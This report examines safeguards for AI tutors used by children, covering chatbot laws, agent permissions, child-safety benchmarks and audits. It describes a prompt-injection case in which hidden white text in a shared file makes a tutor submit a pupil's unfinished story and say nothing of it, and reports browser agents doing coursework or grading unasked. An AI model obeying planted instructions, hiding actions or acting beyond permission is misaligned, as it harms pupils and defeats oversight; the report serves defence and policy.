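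Supporters can reply that a precise list of forbidden phrases would be easy to evade, and that the attorney general can clarify the law through regulations. According to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the attorney general's office helped write the bill, so it should know what the bill was meant to cover. Levy reports that the organisation's founder, Jim Steyer, called it the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. According to LaCasse, Governor Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots posing as friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. Few people would defend such chatbots for a 10-year-old, but the vagueness objection is much stronger for opinions, professional roles and personal details, because ordinary tutoring involves all three. The attorney general should clarify those points first, ideally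 with classroom examples.

CCIA also argued that the bill would "effectively eliminate" adaptive AI tutoring and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. The claim about adaptive tutoring is exaggerated, because exercise scores are enough to choose a pupil's next problem and are not "personal" matters in the ordinary sense. The concern about special education is more serious. Some pupils may need a tool to ask how they feel before they can start work, and New York's law prohibits unprompted questions of that kind and makes no exception for schools. A teacher or aide can ask instead, but not every pupil has one nearby.

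Warmth probably has some value in teaching, and Kim and colleagues' results do not rule out that a tutor would be slightly less helpful without it. The tutor can keep the parts that help with learning, such as patience, courtesy and specific praise. Claims that it feels love, pride or loneliness are false and do not help it explain a topic such as fractions.

CCIA also warned that strict rules could push minors towards unregulated companions. It offered no evidence, but the risk is plausible because two-thirds of the children in the experiment preferred the relational style. Its proposal to protect only children under 13 would leave out the teenagers who most often discuss their feelings with AI. It would be better for the school to make sure that a lonely pupil has a person to talk to.

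## Limiting the actions the agent can take

Even a tutor with a suitable tone can cause trouble outside the chat if it can browse, send messages, submit work, change settings or buy things. A teacher can correct a mistaken answer the next day. But if the tutor hands in the wrong draft or sends a teacher an angry message that the pupil never meant to send, other people may see the result before the pupil does.

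### Instructions hidden in pages and files

The ability to act also makes prompt injection more dangerous. A language model receives the pupil's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of the file for an instruction. Suppose a 13-year-old asks the tutor for feedback on a group story, and a classmate has hidden an instruction in the shared file, in white text, for any AI that reads it to submit the story at once. If the tutor follows the instruction, it hands in an unfinished story under her name, and it may give her feedback without mentioning the submission.

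One planted text can affect every agent that reads it. Anthropic warns that any agent that can both read private data and act for a user is exposed.

Current models resist most of these attacks, but none resists them all. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant.

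If the AI tutors of 2,000 pupils each opened a worksheet containing a planted instruction, those rates would mean 10 to 170 harmful actions. The true number could be zero or close to 2,000, because the rates average many attacks, and a particular text may work on a given model almost every time or almost never. The competitors also knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound.

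Some newer models resist attacks better. In an outside company's test that Anthropic reported in September 2026, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1. The figure was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most others. In Anthropic's own browser test, 2.6% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without extra safeguards and none did with them.

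An agent that resists attacks in one kind of task may not resist them in another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found that none of 140 attacks on two recent models succeeded in browser tasks, but up to 100% succeeded against the same models in coding tasks. Even browser results vary widely. In tests for *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted text led some agents to leak data up to 80% of the time. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A provider should ask for results on the kinds of files and pages its tutor reads, and also design the tutor so that a successful attack can do little harm.

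### Putting the limits in code

A planted instruction may override a rule that exists only as text in the prompt, such as "never send a message without asking". The platform's code can instead check each request against a list of what this pupil's tutor may do and reject any that are not on it.

Many organisations set such limits in policy but don't enforce them in real time. In a survey of IT and security leaders by Delinea, which sells identity security, 99.7% said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools may access, but only about 51% said it checks access against the policy in real time (THE Journal, *Survey Identifies Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools*, 2026). In another vendor's survey, nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorised action by an agent in the past year (Campus Technology,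 *Unexpected AI Agent Activity Reported by Nearly Half of Organizations*, 2026). Both vendors benefit from alarming results, and a suspicion is weak evidence. But a district can easily check its own product by logging in as a test pupil and asking the tutor to do something it shouldn't.

The code can also prevent the tutor from combining risky abilities. For example, once the tutor has opened a page from the open web, the code could block it from sending or submitting anything until the pupil starts a new chat. A pupil who has just used the tutor for research would then have to submit her essay herself, which takes a few seconds.

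The tutor should never be able to change its own safety settings. If it could switch on its memory or extend a pupil's time limit, a planted instruction could make it remove protections that only a parent can change under Adam's Law.

### The AFT rule on action-taking features

The AFT standard, published by the National Academy for AI Instruction, covers any AI feature that can "initiate, approve, transmit, modify, or execute actions on behalf of a user". Schools must be able to switch these features off for students. If a feature's actions have consequences outside the AI provider's own systems, it must stay off for students until an authorised administrator enables it. Once enabled, it must have limited permissions, appropriate human oversight and complete logs. Providers may not activate new kinds of autonomous action without notifying the school and giving it a way to control them.

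The standard makes an exception for safety functions, so software that detects bullying, self-harm, abuse or threats of violence may be on from the start. However, it may not take an action with outside consequences unless a person reviews the case or the school has approved controls for it. The tutor's crisis detector could therefore flag a pupil's message for a reviewer from the first day, but it could not text her parents on its own without the district's prior approval. The exception is sensible because some schools would forget to switch on a detector that was off by default. The same wording might let a district approve automatic calls to the police, so the district should list the alerts it allows and leave those calls off the list.

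The off-by-default rule covers only actions outside the provider's systems, which leaves a gap. Microsoft, for example, runs email, documents and class assignments itself, so a message from its AI to a teacher might never leave its systems, and the rule arguably would not apply. A district can close the gap in its own contract by extending the rule to any action that another person sees or that the pupil cannot undo.

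Other companies are accepting similar terms. *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in November to safeguards a teachers' union had demanded for Claude for Teachers. A product for teachers, though, raises fewer of these problems than one that acts for a 10-year-old.

### Permissions for the example tutor

The ages and approvers below are suggestions for the example district.

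| Action | Age | Who approves it | Data exposed | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a set text | All pupils | The teacher, by assigning it | The question and relevant passages, to the model provider | Nothing to undo |
| Search the open web | 13 and over | An administrator, then the teacher for each class | Search terms, to the search company | No |
| Message a teacher | All pupils | An administrator enables it; the pupil confirms each message | The message and her name, to one teacher | Only during a short delay before sending |
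| Submit an essay | 13 and over | An administrator enables it; the pupil confirms each essay | The essay, her name and the time, to the teacher | Usually, until the deadline |
| Join an outside service | Nobody, through the tutor | The district, with a parent's permission where the law requires it | Name, email address, age and whatever else the service collects | Only partly, since the service may keep the data |

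Reading a set text is the safest action, but the file can contain planted instructions if pupils can edit it. Pupils under 13 can search a list of approved sites instead of the open web. They don't need the tutor to submit essays, because their teacher can open the drafts on the platform. Joining an outside service is the riskiest action. The tutor would have to accept terms and state an age, and a wrong age could let an 11-year-old join without the parental permission that COPPA requires.

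The platform should remove names and personal details from web search terms before they leave its server. The district also has to consider whether the search engine adds its own AI. In autumn 2026 Google told schools that they could keep its search engine only if they enabled its AI services. *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS* (Mir, 2026) reports that Google then separated the services and turned them off by default, but still intends search to work like a chatbot. Some districts had already found ways to avoid AI answers. *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* (Rubin) describes a browser plug-in that Fairfax County in Virginia built to hide them from students. New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines in November.

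When the tutor asks a pupil to confirm a message, the platform's code should show her the exact text and the recipient, not the model's summary, which a planted instruction could make false. The platform should ask for confirmation only when someone else will receive something. If pupils have to approve every page the tutor opens, they will soon click "yes" without reading.

### What to record

An agent's final answer can leave out what it did, so the log has to come from the platform's code. For each action, the code should record:

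- the pupil's account and the time
- the files and pages the tutor had read in that chat
- the exact action requested and the permission that allowed it
- who confirmed it, and whether it succeeded

The list of files and pages matters most after an attack, because it lets an investigator find the planted text and every other pupil whose tutor read it.

The AFT standard's 180-day minimum for logs applies here too, and ordinary users must not be able to alter the logs. The log can refer to a message by its record number to avoid creating another copy of pupils' writing. The example district deletes the chat after 90 days, so for the next three months the log will show that the tutor sent a message but not what it wrote. If someone complains before the chat is deleted, the district can pause its deletion.

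Dziemian and colleagues note that action histories are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so the code should also check for unusual patterns. If 50 pupils' tutors try to send the same message within ten minutes, the code should block all the messages and alert an administrator. The administrator needs a single switch that turns off every agent action in the district.

### When browser agents do the coursework

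A district can restrict its own tutor, but pupils can also use outside agents. Some web browsers now include an agent that can log in to a learning platform with a student's password and do the work. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) says that by November 2025, faculty at California's community colleges were reporting that such agents completed quizzes, discussions and assignments on Canvas, a widely used platform. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills tested Perplexity's Comet browser in a free Canvas account, and it went straight to completing quizzes. University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* mentions a report that Comet once logged in to Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked.

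In February 2026, the website for a product called Einstein promised that it would log in to Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers and submit homework, as quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *straws in wind part 272* (2026). The company softened these promises and then took the site down. According to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*, it did so because of a cease-and-desist demand from the firm that licenses Albert Einstein's name. According to a note to an Inside Higher Ed story, Instructure, which owns Canvas, sent such a letter. Both may have complained, but a trademark claim won't stop a similar product with a different name. By August, some American students were handing whole online courses to agents, according to IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

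Colleges asked the platforms for help. Foothill College wanted Canvas to detect and block agents that imitate students. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* reports that the Modern Language Association, which represents scholars of language and literature, had called in October 2025 for institutions to be able to block agents. Canvas did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. Anthology, which then owned the rival platform Blackboard, advised institutions in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* to consider teaching methods that encourage authentic work. Hill's *Instructure Releases the IgniteAI Agent* reports that Instructure, the company behind Canvas, released its own agent to American Canvas customers in 2026. Mills knew of no AI company that had described any steps to stop its agents from doing coursework.

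Blocking agents is difficult because they use the student's own login and can look like an ordinary browser. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* states that learning platforms currently cannot detect agent activity. Most reports of it come from colleges, where some courses take place entirely online. A district with pupils aged 9 to 16 has better options because it can block AI browsers on school laptops, though not on home computers, and teachers can have pupils write graded work in class or explain an essay aloud.

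Outside agents also threaten privacy. Mix 94.5's *Cheating beyond ChatGPT* reports that a researcher found AI browser assistants on Canvas collected students' academic records and shared them with other sites. An agent with a pupil's password can open anything she can, including her grades and her classmates' posts, and the district has no contract with the company that runs the agent. Schools should explain these risks to families when they explain the rules on cheating.

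### Who answers for a commitment made for a minor

Suppose a 15-year-old asks the tutor for help with citations, and it signs her up for a free trial that turns into a $12 monthly subscription. In most American states a minor can cancel a contract, with exceptions for necessities such as food. California also bars minors from delegating power, which may mean she could not authorise the tutor to sign anything for her. It is unclear how a court would apply that rule to software. The seller could point to the state's electronic transactions law, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviews it.

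The girl can therefore probably get out of the subscription. Her parents would not usually owe money under a contract they never made, though they may have to dispute the charge if the tutor used their card. If the seller wants compensation, the platform provider is the most natural party to seek it from, because it built the tool and decided what it could do. A court might also hold the district responsible if its administrator had enabled purchases.

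Companies have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind American courts and did not involve a child, but its reasoning would also apply to an AI tutor that signs up a pupil without permission.

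The AFT standard requires that schools be able to disable purchases and commitments, but does not specify who pays if one goes wrong. The provider promises to defend the Academy and the union against claims from schools and users. A district gets only the remedies in its own agreement, so that agreement should make the provider responsible for any commitment the tutor makes outside its permissions.

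Most of these disputes can be prevented if the tutor has no payment method and cannot open accounts. The tutor can still make informal commitments, for example by telling a teacher that a pupil will finish her essay by Friday. The teacher should hold the pupil to that deadline only if the log records that the pupil confirmed the message.

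## Testing before release and auditing afterwards

Even with careful instructions, good filters and a short list of permitted actions, a provider may not know how the tutor will answer a worried 10-year-old. To find out, the provider has to send the tutor the kinds of messages children write and check the answers, before any pupil uses it and again whenever something changes. Researchers have published collections of such messages, called benchmarks, which are a good source of test questions. But benchmark scores are weaker evidence about a finished tutor than marketing might suggest.

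### Four child-safety benchmarks

*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 200 prompts adapted from collections meant for adults and from studies of how children behave. People marked each answer as safe or harmful and placed it on a scale from a firm, helpful refusal to active encouragement of harm. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark, with 1,283 prompts on risks such as emotional dependency and dangerous pranks.

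The other two are from 2026. KIDBench is the set of questions that Arif and colleagues used to test how models answer children aged 7 to 11. CAREBench, by Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, covers children in difficulty and people who want to use AI to harm children.

| Benchmark | Ages | Test | Models | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Child-LLM | 7–12 and 13–17 | 200 single prompts | 8 | People | 71.5% to 95.0% of answers safe |
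| SproutBench | 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18 | 1,283 single prompts | 47 | Unclear: a language model or psychologists | Averages of 3.26 to 4.61 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| KIDBench | 7–11 | 500 single questions and 100 simulated conversations | 13 | One language model | Averages of 2.74 to 3.31 on a scale of 1 to 5, rising to between 3.8 and 4.98 once the model knew the child's age |
| CAREBench | Under 18 | 500 single prompts | 7 | Three language models | 2.3% to 58.0% of answers unacceptable |

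The 2025 results are now mainly useful for ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on Safe-Child-LLM and Mistral-7B did worst, but no provider would choose either for a new tutor today. The top scorer on SproutBench was a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model known for refusing harmless requests. Both papers also have problems with their methods. Jiao and colleagues' guide to their scale includes an example of "partial compliance" in which the reply contains no harmful information, warns a child that purging can damage her health and suggests a doctor. Xing and colleagues give two accounts of who scored the answers, and their counts of adapted and new prompts do not add up to 1,283.

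On SproutBench, models that scored higher on interactivity tended to score lower on suitability for the child's age, with a correlation of −0.48. This is a reason to retest a tutor after making it more engaging, although a correlation across 47 old models doesn't prove that lively answers are less suitable.

CAREBench covers newer models, and its category results are more useful to a school than the overall ones. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest overall failure rate, 2.3%, but it failed 26% of the prompts in which a child uses AI in place of a therapist and 17% of those on emotional dependency. A tutor's pupils are much more likely to send messages like these than to ask for help with extortion. A provider that quotes only the 2.3% to a district would therefore make the model look safer for pupils than it is.

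### What changes when the model knows the child's age

KIDBench scores rose by an average of 1.67 points when an instruction stated the child's age, and hints in the child's own wording gave about half that gain.

Part of that gain comes from how the test works. The scorer judged every answer by what suits a child, even when the model had no reason to think a child was asking. Unsurprisingly, 88% of the answers to questions with no sign of a child were a poor fit for a child's stage of development. The tutor can always get a pupil's grade from the roster, so its provider should look at the scores for tests where the age was stated. The low scores are a better guide to what happens when a child uses a parent's chatbot account.

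Hints also raised the share of answers with factual errors from 3.4% to 7.6%, perhaps because models make mistakes when they simplify. Teachers should therefore check the tutor's simplified explanations for accuracy as well as tone.

Arif and colleagues also examined 65 answers to prompts in which a parent or relative might be the one causing harm. About a quarter recommended talking to a parent or family member without warning that this person might be involved. Only 31% explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved. Telling a grown-up at home is good advice for most worried children but dangerous for a few, and a test set without such cases would not reveal the problem.

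### Quality falls in long conversations

To test conversations, Arif and colleagues had one language model play a child and ask another model five questions in a row. The weaker models' answers got steadily worse, while the stronger models' answers stayed fairly stable. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

The decline came mostly from blunt refusals and a less supportive tone, and much less from harmful content. Turning away a child who keeps asking is still a failure for a tutor, because a pupil who asks a fourth question about puberty may need the answer more than one who stops after the first.

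Simulated children are a weak substitute for real ones. Three people rated 100 of the simulated child's questions and found 70% clearly child-like, 26% child-like with minor problems and 4% not child-like. The simulated conversations were also only five questions long, which is short for a tutor whose pupils send an average of 20 messages a day. Real pupils change the subject, misspell words, go back to their fractions and return the next day. Simulations can show that a model has a weakness, but not how often pupils will encounter it.

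### When a language model does the scoring

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so most benchmarks use model-based scoring, in which another language model grades each answer against written rules. Arif and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was consistent and cheap and gave lower scores than the six other models they compared it with. They did not calibrate its scores against those of experts, so the lower scores are not necessarily more accurate.

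Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did more checking, comparing the judgments of their panel of three models with those of parents. The panel's agreement with parents was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two parents judging the same answers scored about 0.52. The panel thus agreed with parents about as well as another parent did, but parents disagreed with each other on roughly one answer in five.

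A scoring model may also give higher scores to models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight in CAREBench's scoring panel, and a Claude model ranked first. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole ranking, because GPT-5.4 was also on the panel and ranked last. When the panel accepted one answer to a prompt and rejected another, people preferred the accepted one 89% of the time. Still, a provider should test a model with a scorer from a different company.

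CAREBench has a larger gap because it doesn't test whether models refuse too much. A model that answered every prompt with the same one-line refusal would pass 99.9% of the time. A provider that tuned its tutor to CAREBench alone could end up with one that refuses to discuss the Holocaust. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests.

Arif and colleagues also released two models. KIDGuardLlama is a small model that imitates DeepSeek's scoring. It matched DeepSeek's score about 80% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time, so a provider could use it as a cheap first check, although it will also have learned DeepSeek's mistakes. KIDLlama writes answers for children. Three people compared its answers with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, the strongest model in the automatic tests, and each preferred KIDLlama in 53 to 56 of 90 cases.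 These comparisons are better evidence than KIDLlama's automatic scores, because DeepSeek's judgments influenced both its training and those scores. The researchers describe both models as research artefacts, and neither is ready to run a classroom tutor by itself.

### What 300 passed tests can prove

Suppose the provider sends the tutor 300 different risky messages and every answer is acceptable. The provider can then be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 1%, because a tutor that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests (0.99^300). The provider still can't rule out a failure rate of 0.5%.

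If 1% of the district's 200,000 daily messages are risky, the tutor receives 2,000 risky messages a day. A tutor that passed every test could still fail on 1% of these, which would mean 20 bad answers a day.

| Test result | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 | 1% | 20 |
| One failure in 300 | 1.6% | 31 |
| No failures in 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| No failures in 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

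For a clean result, a good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests.

The calculation works only if the tests are independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten situations are closer to ten tests than to 300, and ten tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. The test messages must also resemble what pupils send. If most of them openly ask for weapons or pornography, passing them is weak evidence that the agent will respond well to a child who mentions in the middle of an essay that she has stopped eating.

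Scoring errors weaken the result further. If the scoring model detects only 80% of bad answers, a clean run of 300 is still consistent with a true rate of about 1.25%, or 25 bad answers a day. The provider can estimate how many bad answers the model misses by having people grade a random sample of the answers it passed.

### A test plan for the tutor

The benchmarks mostly test a model on its own, but pupils use a finished product that adds instructions, filters, files and perhaps a memory. Testers should therefore log in with pupil accounts and use the same interface as pupils. The numbers below are suggestions for the example district.

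| What to test | How | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ages and languages | 300 risky messages for ages 9–12 and 300 for ages 13–16, each in English and Spanish | A good result for English-speaking teenagers proves nothing about younger pupils who write in Spanish |
| Long conversations | 100 conversations of 20 messages, some continued the next day | Answers can get worse, and filters can lose track |
| Harmless questions | 300 questions that the tutor must answer | A tutor that refuses everything would pass the other tests |
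| Danger at home | 100 messages by child-protection specialists, some accusing a parent | The tutor must not send a child back to the person hurting her |
| Actions | Worksheets with planted instructions, for every permitted action | A safe answer can hide an unsafe action |

The first row alone requires 1,200 messages. A provider with a small budget could start with fewer, but it should report the higher failure rate that the smaller test cannot rule out. It should not pool the four groups and present the combined result as if it held for each of them.

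The same prompt can also produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Arif and colleagues turned off the random variation in their models' answers, which makes a test easier to repeat but less like real use. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues ran their whole benchmark three times and averaged the results. A provider should also repeat its prompts, and count a prompt as failed if any of the answers is dangerous. Repeats reveal unstable answers, but they don't count as extra independent tests.

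Experts should help write the messages as well as grade the answers. A clinical psychologist who reviewed CAREBench prompts on mental health rated 73% of them very realistic, and the researchers revised those the psychologist flagged. A teacher, a child psychologist and a fluent Spanish speaker could each read 300 of the tutor's answers, chosen at random, plus every answer the scorer rejected. At two minutes an answer, the random sample would take each of them ten hours.

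The provider should keep part of its test set secret. Once prompts are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well on them without being safer. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have held back a pool of prompts to check for this.

### Trials with real children

Adults cannot predict everything a 9-year-old will do, so the provider also needs to watch children use the tutor in a trial. The tutor should pass all its other tests first. The provider should never ask children to provoke harmful answers. Adult testers can do that before the trial.

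A first trial might involve 30 pupils who have agreed to take part and whose parents have given permission. They would do ordinary maths and writing tasks for two weeks with a teacher in the room. A trained reviewer would watch for alerts during every session, and one serious failure would stop the trial. Pupils should know that adults will read their chats and that leaving the trial will not affect their grades. The provider should delete the chats after analysing them, except any it must keep by law.

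Such a trial is too small to measure rare failures. Thirty pupils who each send 20 messages a day for ten school days produce 6,000 messages, of which about 60 would be risky at the rate assumed above. Even if the tutor handled all 60 well, its true failure rate on such messages could be as high as 5%. The trial is better at finding problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a pupil who mistakes the crisis button for a help button, or one who thinks closing the laptop deletes the chat.

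### Risk assessments and usability tests under Adam's Law

If the tutor is a companion chatbot, Adam's Law will make some of this testing compulsory. From 1 July 2027, the operator must carry out and document a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. Under the text published by CalMatters, the assessment must summarise any evaluation of four kinds of harm to children:

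- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The operator must describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and name any child-safety experts who helped it develop new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. This is a good rule because none of the four benchmarks tests a product with its own filters and worksheets. The operator must then take reasonable steps against the risks it finds and document them.

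The law does not set a minimum number of tests or a maximum failure rate. The Assembly committee's July analysis describes an earlier draft that would have required operators to assess how risks differ between age groups and to draw on real usage data. The enacted text omits both requirements. A provider should do both anyway, since a single average for pupils aged 9 to 16 can hide a serious problem among the youngest.

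By 1 January 2028 and every two years after that, the operator must also test its interface with representative samples of children and parents to make sure that people can find and use the safety features. For the tutor, a tester could ask a 9-year-old to report a bad answer and a parent to switch off the memory, without telling either where to look. If only 12 of 20 parents can switch off the memory, the setting leaves many families unprotected. To be representative, the samples should include parents who speak little English and children with disabilities.

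### Reporting incidents

Testing will miss some failures, so the law also requires that anyone, including a teacher, parent or researcher, be able to report a child-safety incident directly to the operator. By 1 January 2028, the state attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints about companion chatbots.

Reporting is "public" only in the sense that members of the public may send reports. The draft that the committee analysed would also have let outsiders see other people's reports, but the final law does not. If 40 parents report the same failure, each may think it happened only to their child. The law also sets no deadline for a reply. California's 2025 chatbot law, SB 243, adds a little transparency by requiring operators, from July 2027, to send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online.

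A useful process would act on complaints as well as collect them. Suppose a boy writes that his stepfather hit him, the tutor tells him to talk to his stepfather, and his mother reports it. The provider should first make sure someone is helping the boy. Engineers should then try to reproduce the answer, search for similar cases, fix the fault and add several versions of the boy's message to the permanent test set. The provider should tell the mother and the district what it found. It could also publish a count of incidents by type every few months, with no details that might identify a child.

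Because most children never report what upsets them, the provider should also review randomly chosen chats.

### Retesting after a model update

An AI tutor can change overnight without any work by the platform provider, because the model provider may replace the underlying model. Updates often help. GPT-5.4 failed 58% of the prompts in CAREBench, and GPT-5.5 did much better. But GPT-5.5 still failed 56% of the prompts in which a child treats AI as human or conscious, and OpenAI's tests found that a later model did worse in some difficult conversations about self-harm.

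The platform provider should therefore ask for a fixed model version and advance notice of its retirement. Before switching versions, it should run its full test set on both and have a person read every answer that passed before and fails now, because an overall improvement can hide a new fault in one language or subject.

If the new version passes, the provider can release it to a small group first. Suppose 500 of the older pupils get it and send about 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are risky. If the new version fails on 1% of risky messages, the provider would expect one bad answer a day, and at 2% it would expect two. Nobody could tell these rates apart after one day, but they would probably be distinguishable after 14 school days, when the expected totals would be 14 and 28. Staff or a scoring model would have to check the answers to all 1,400 risky messages to count the failures.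 The provider also needs to be able to switch back to the old version within minutes.

Changes to an agent's instructions, filters or memory can do as much damage as a new model. To catch unannounced changes, software could send the same 50 test messages from a dummy account every night and alert an engineer if the answers shift.

Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. Switching to a new model would usually qualify, but adding a fractions worksheet would not. If the model changes without notice, the operator could breach the law before it knows about the change, which is another reason to insist on a fixed version.

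### Do audits check outcomes or paperwork?

The law also requires independent child safety audits, and Governor Gavin Newsom's office calls this requirement the first in the country, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). A chatbot already on the market needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, and one released after that date needs an audit before release. Further audits follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, so it has an incentive to find no increase.

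Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from these audits until 2032, and that covers many school products. According to the committee analysis, the American Innovators Network, an industry group, complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The exemption addresses that concern, but a child is no safer with a small company's tutor than with a large one's. The law will not require anyone to audit the example district's tutor before 2032 unless its provider reaches the $500 million threshold.

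A separate law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), governs the auditors. The state must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and only registered auditors may carry out these audits from that day. The first child safety audits are due by the same date, so operators that wait may struggle to find a registered auditor. Auditors may not have interests that would compromise their independence, and may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, which would have better protected against auditors favouring a company they hoped would hire them.

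OpenAI supported AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The objection has some merit, since a provider that sells in ten states could face ten separate audits. Adam's Law reduces this problem by accepting an audit done for another law if the audit's scope is substantially similar.

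More seriously, these audits may not reveal how the chatbot treats children. The law defines them as assessments of "internal controls, processes, and systems". The auditor must report whether the operator has set up suitable policies and followed them, and describe the operator's tests of its protections, but doesn't have to run any tests of its own. An operator could document a 5% failure rate on self-harm messages, describe its efforts to reduce that rate, and still receive a clean report.

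Checking documents is still worthwhile. An auditor with access to the operator's records can discover that nobody reads alerts at weekends, or that the company skipped its tests before the last three releases. An outsider with a test account would struggle to find either. If the standard were instead a fixed maximum failure rate, an operator could meet it by choosing easy test messages.

The documents an auditor reviews describe the past, and models change much faster than the two-year audit cycle. A report could be accurate when the auditor signs it, but the operator could replace the model it describes a month later. The public will also learn little from the report, because the operator has to post only a high-level summary. The attorney general receives a somewhat fuller summary, can obtain the whole report only for cause and must keep it confidential. The earlier draft called for annual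 audits, a yearly public report and researcher access to anonymised audit data, all of which would have made weak audits easier to spot.

An auditor can do more than the law requires. To check the crisis protocol, for example, an auditor could read the document and confirm that it names a person to receive alerts. The auditor could also send "i wont be here friday and nobody will care" from a test account in the evening and time how long a human takes to respond. Only the test message would reveal problems such as alerts going to the inbox of a counsellor who has left.

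A district can make checks like these before 2029. Two staff members with test accounts could send the tutor 300 messages that the provider has never seen. At three minutes per message, this would take about 15 hours of work in total. If they find ten bad answers when the provider's own assessment reported none in 300, the district should ask to see the provider's test messages before it lets pupils keep using the tutor.

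## Writing the contract, securing the data and handling a breach

A district can demand a provider's test messages, zero data retention, a fixed model version or an evening phone call to a counsellor only if its contract entitles it to them. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States stopped most pupils from using AI in school while they examine, among other things, what their contracts allow.

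### Why New York City and Los Angeles paused

New York City's pause on pupils' use of AI lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers 2-K, a programme for two-year-olds, through 8th grade. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school pupils may use five approved tools under a teacher's supervision, including the maths tool Edia for 20 minutes a week. The city bans companion chatbots in every grade. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI, and there are exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English.

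The city's reasons were mostly about learning. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), the mayor said he had seen no study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. Schools chancellor Kamar Samuels argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems, and he did not want tools in classrooms if parents and teachers don't know what information those tools collect. Parents had also pushed hard for a pause. *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that a draft policy in March would have left most decisions to teachers, and that Samuels later admitted it "missed the mark".

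The city is also switching off or dropping the AI in more than 38 products that schools already used. If a company cannot switch off the AI, the city stops using the whole product. A district should therefore ask for a contract that lets it turn off a product's AI tutor and keep using its worksheets.

Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI for all grades, an estimated 378,000 pupils. Administrators imposed the block on their own authority, and school board members learned of it at a committee meeting, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Previously, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. Filtering software enforces the block on the district's laptops and tablets. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, notes that it does not apply to a pupil's own device unless she signs in with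 her district profile.

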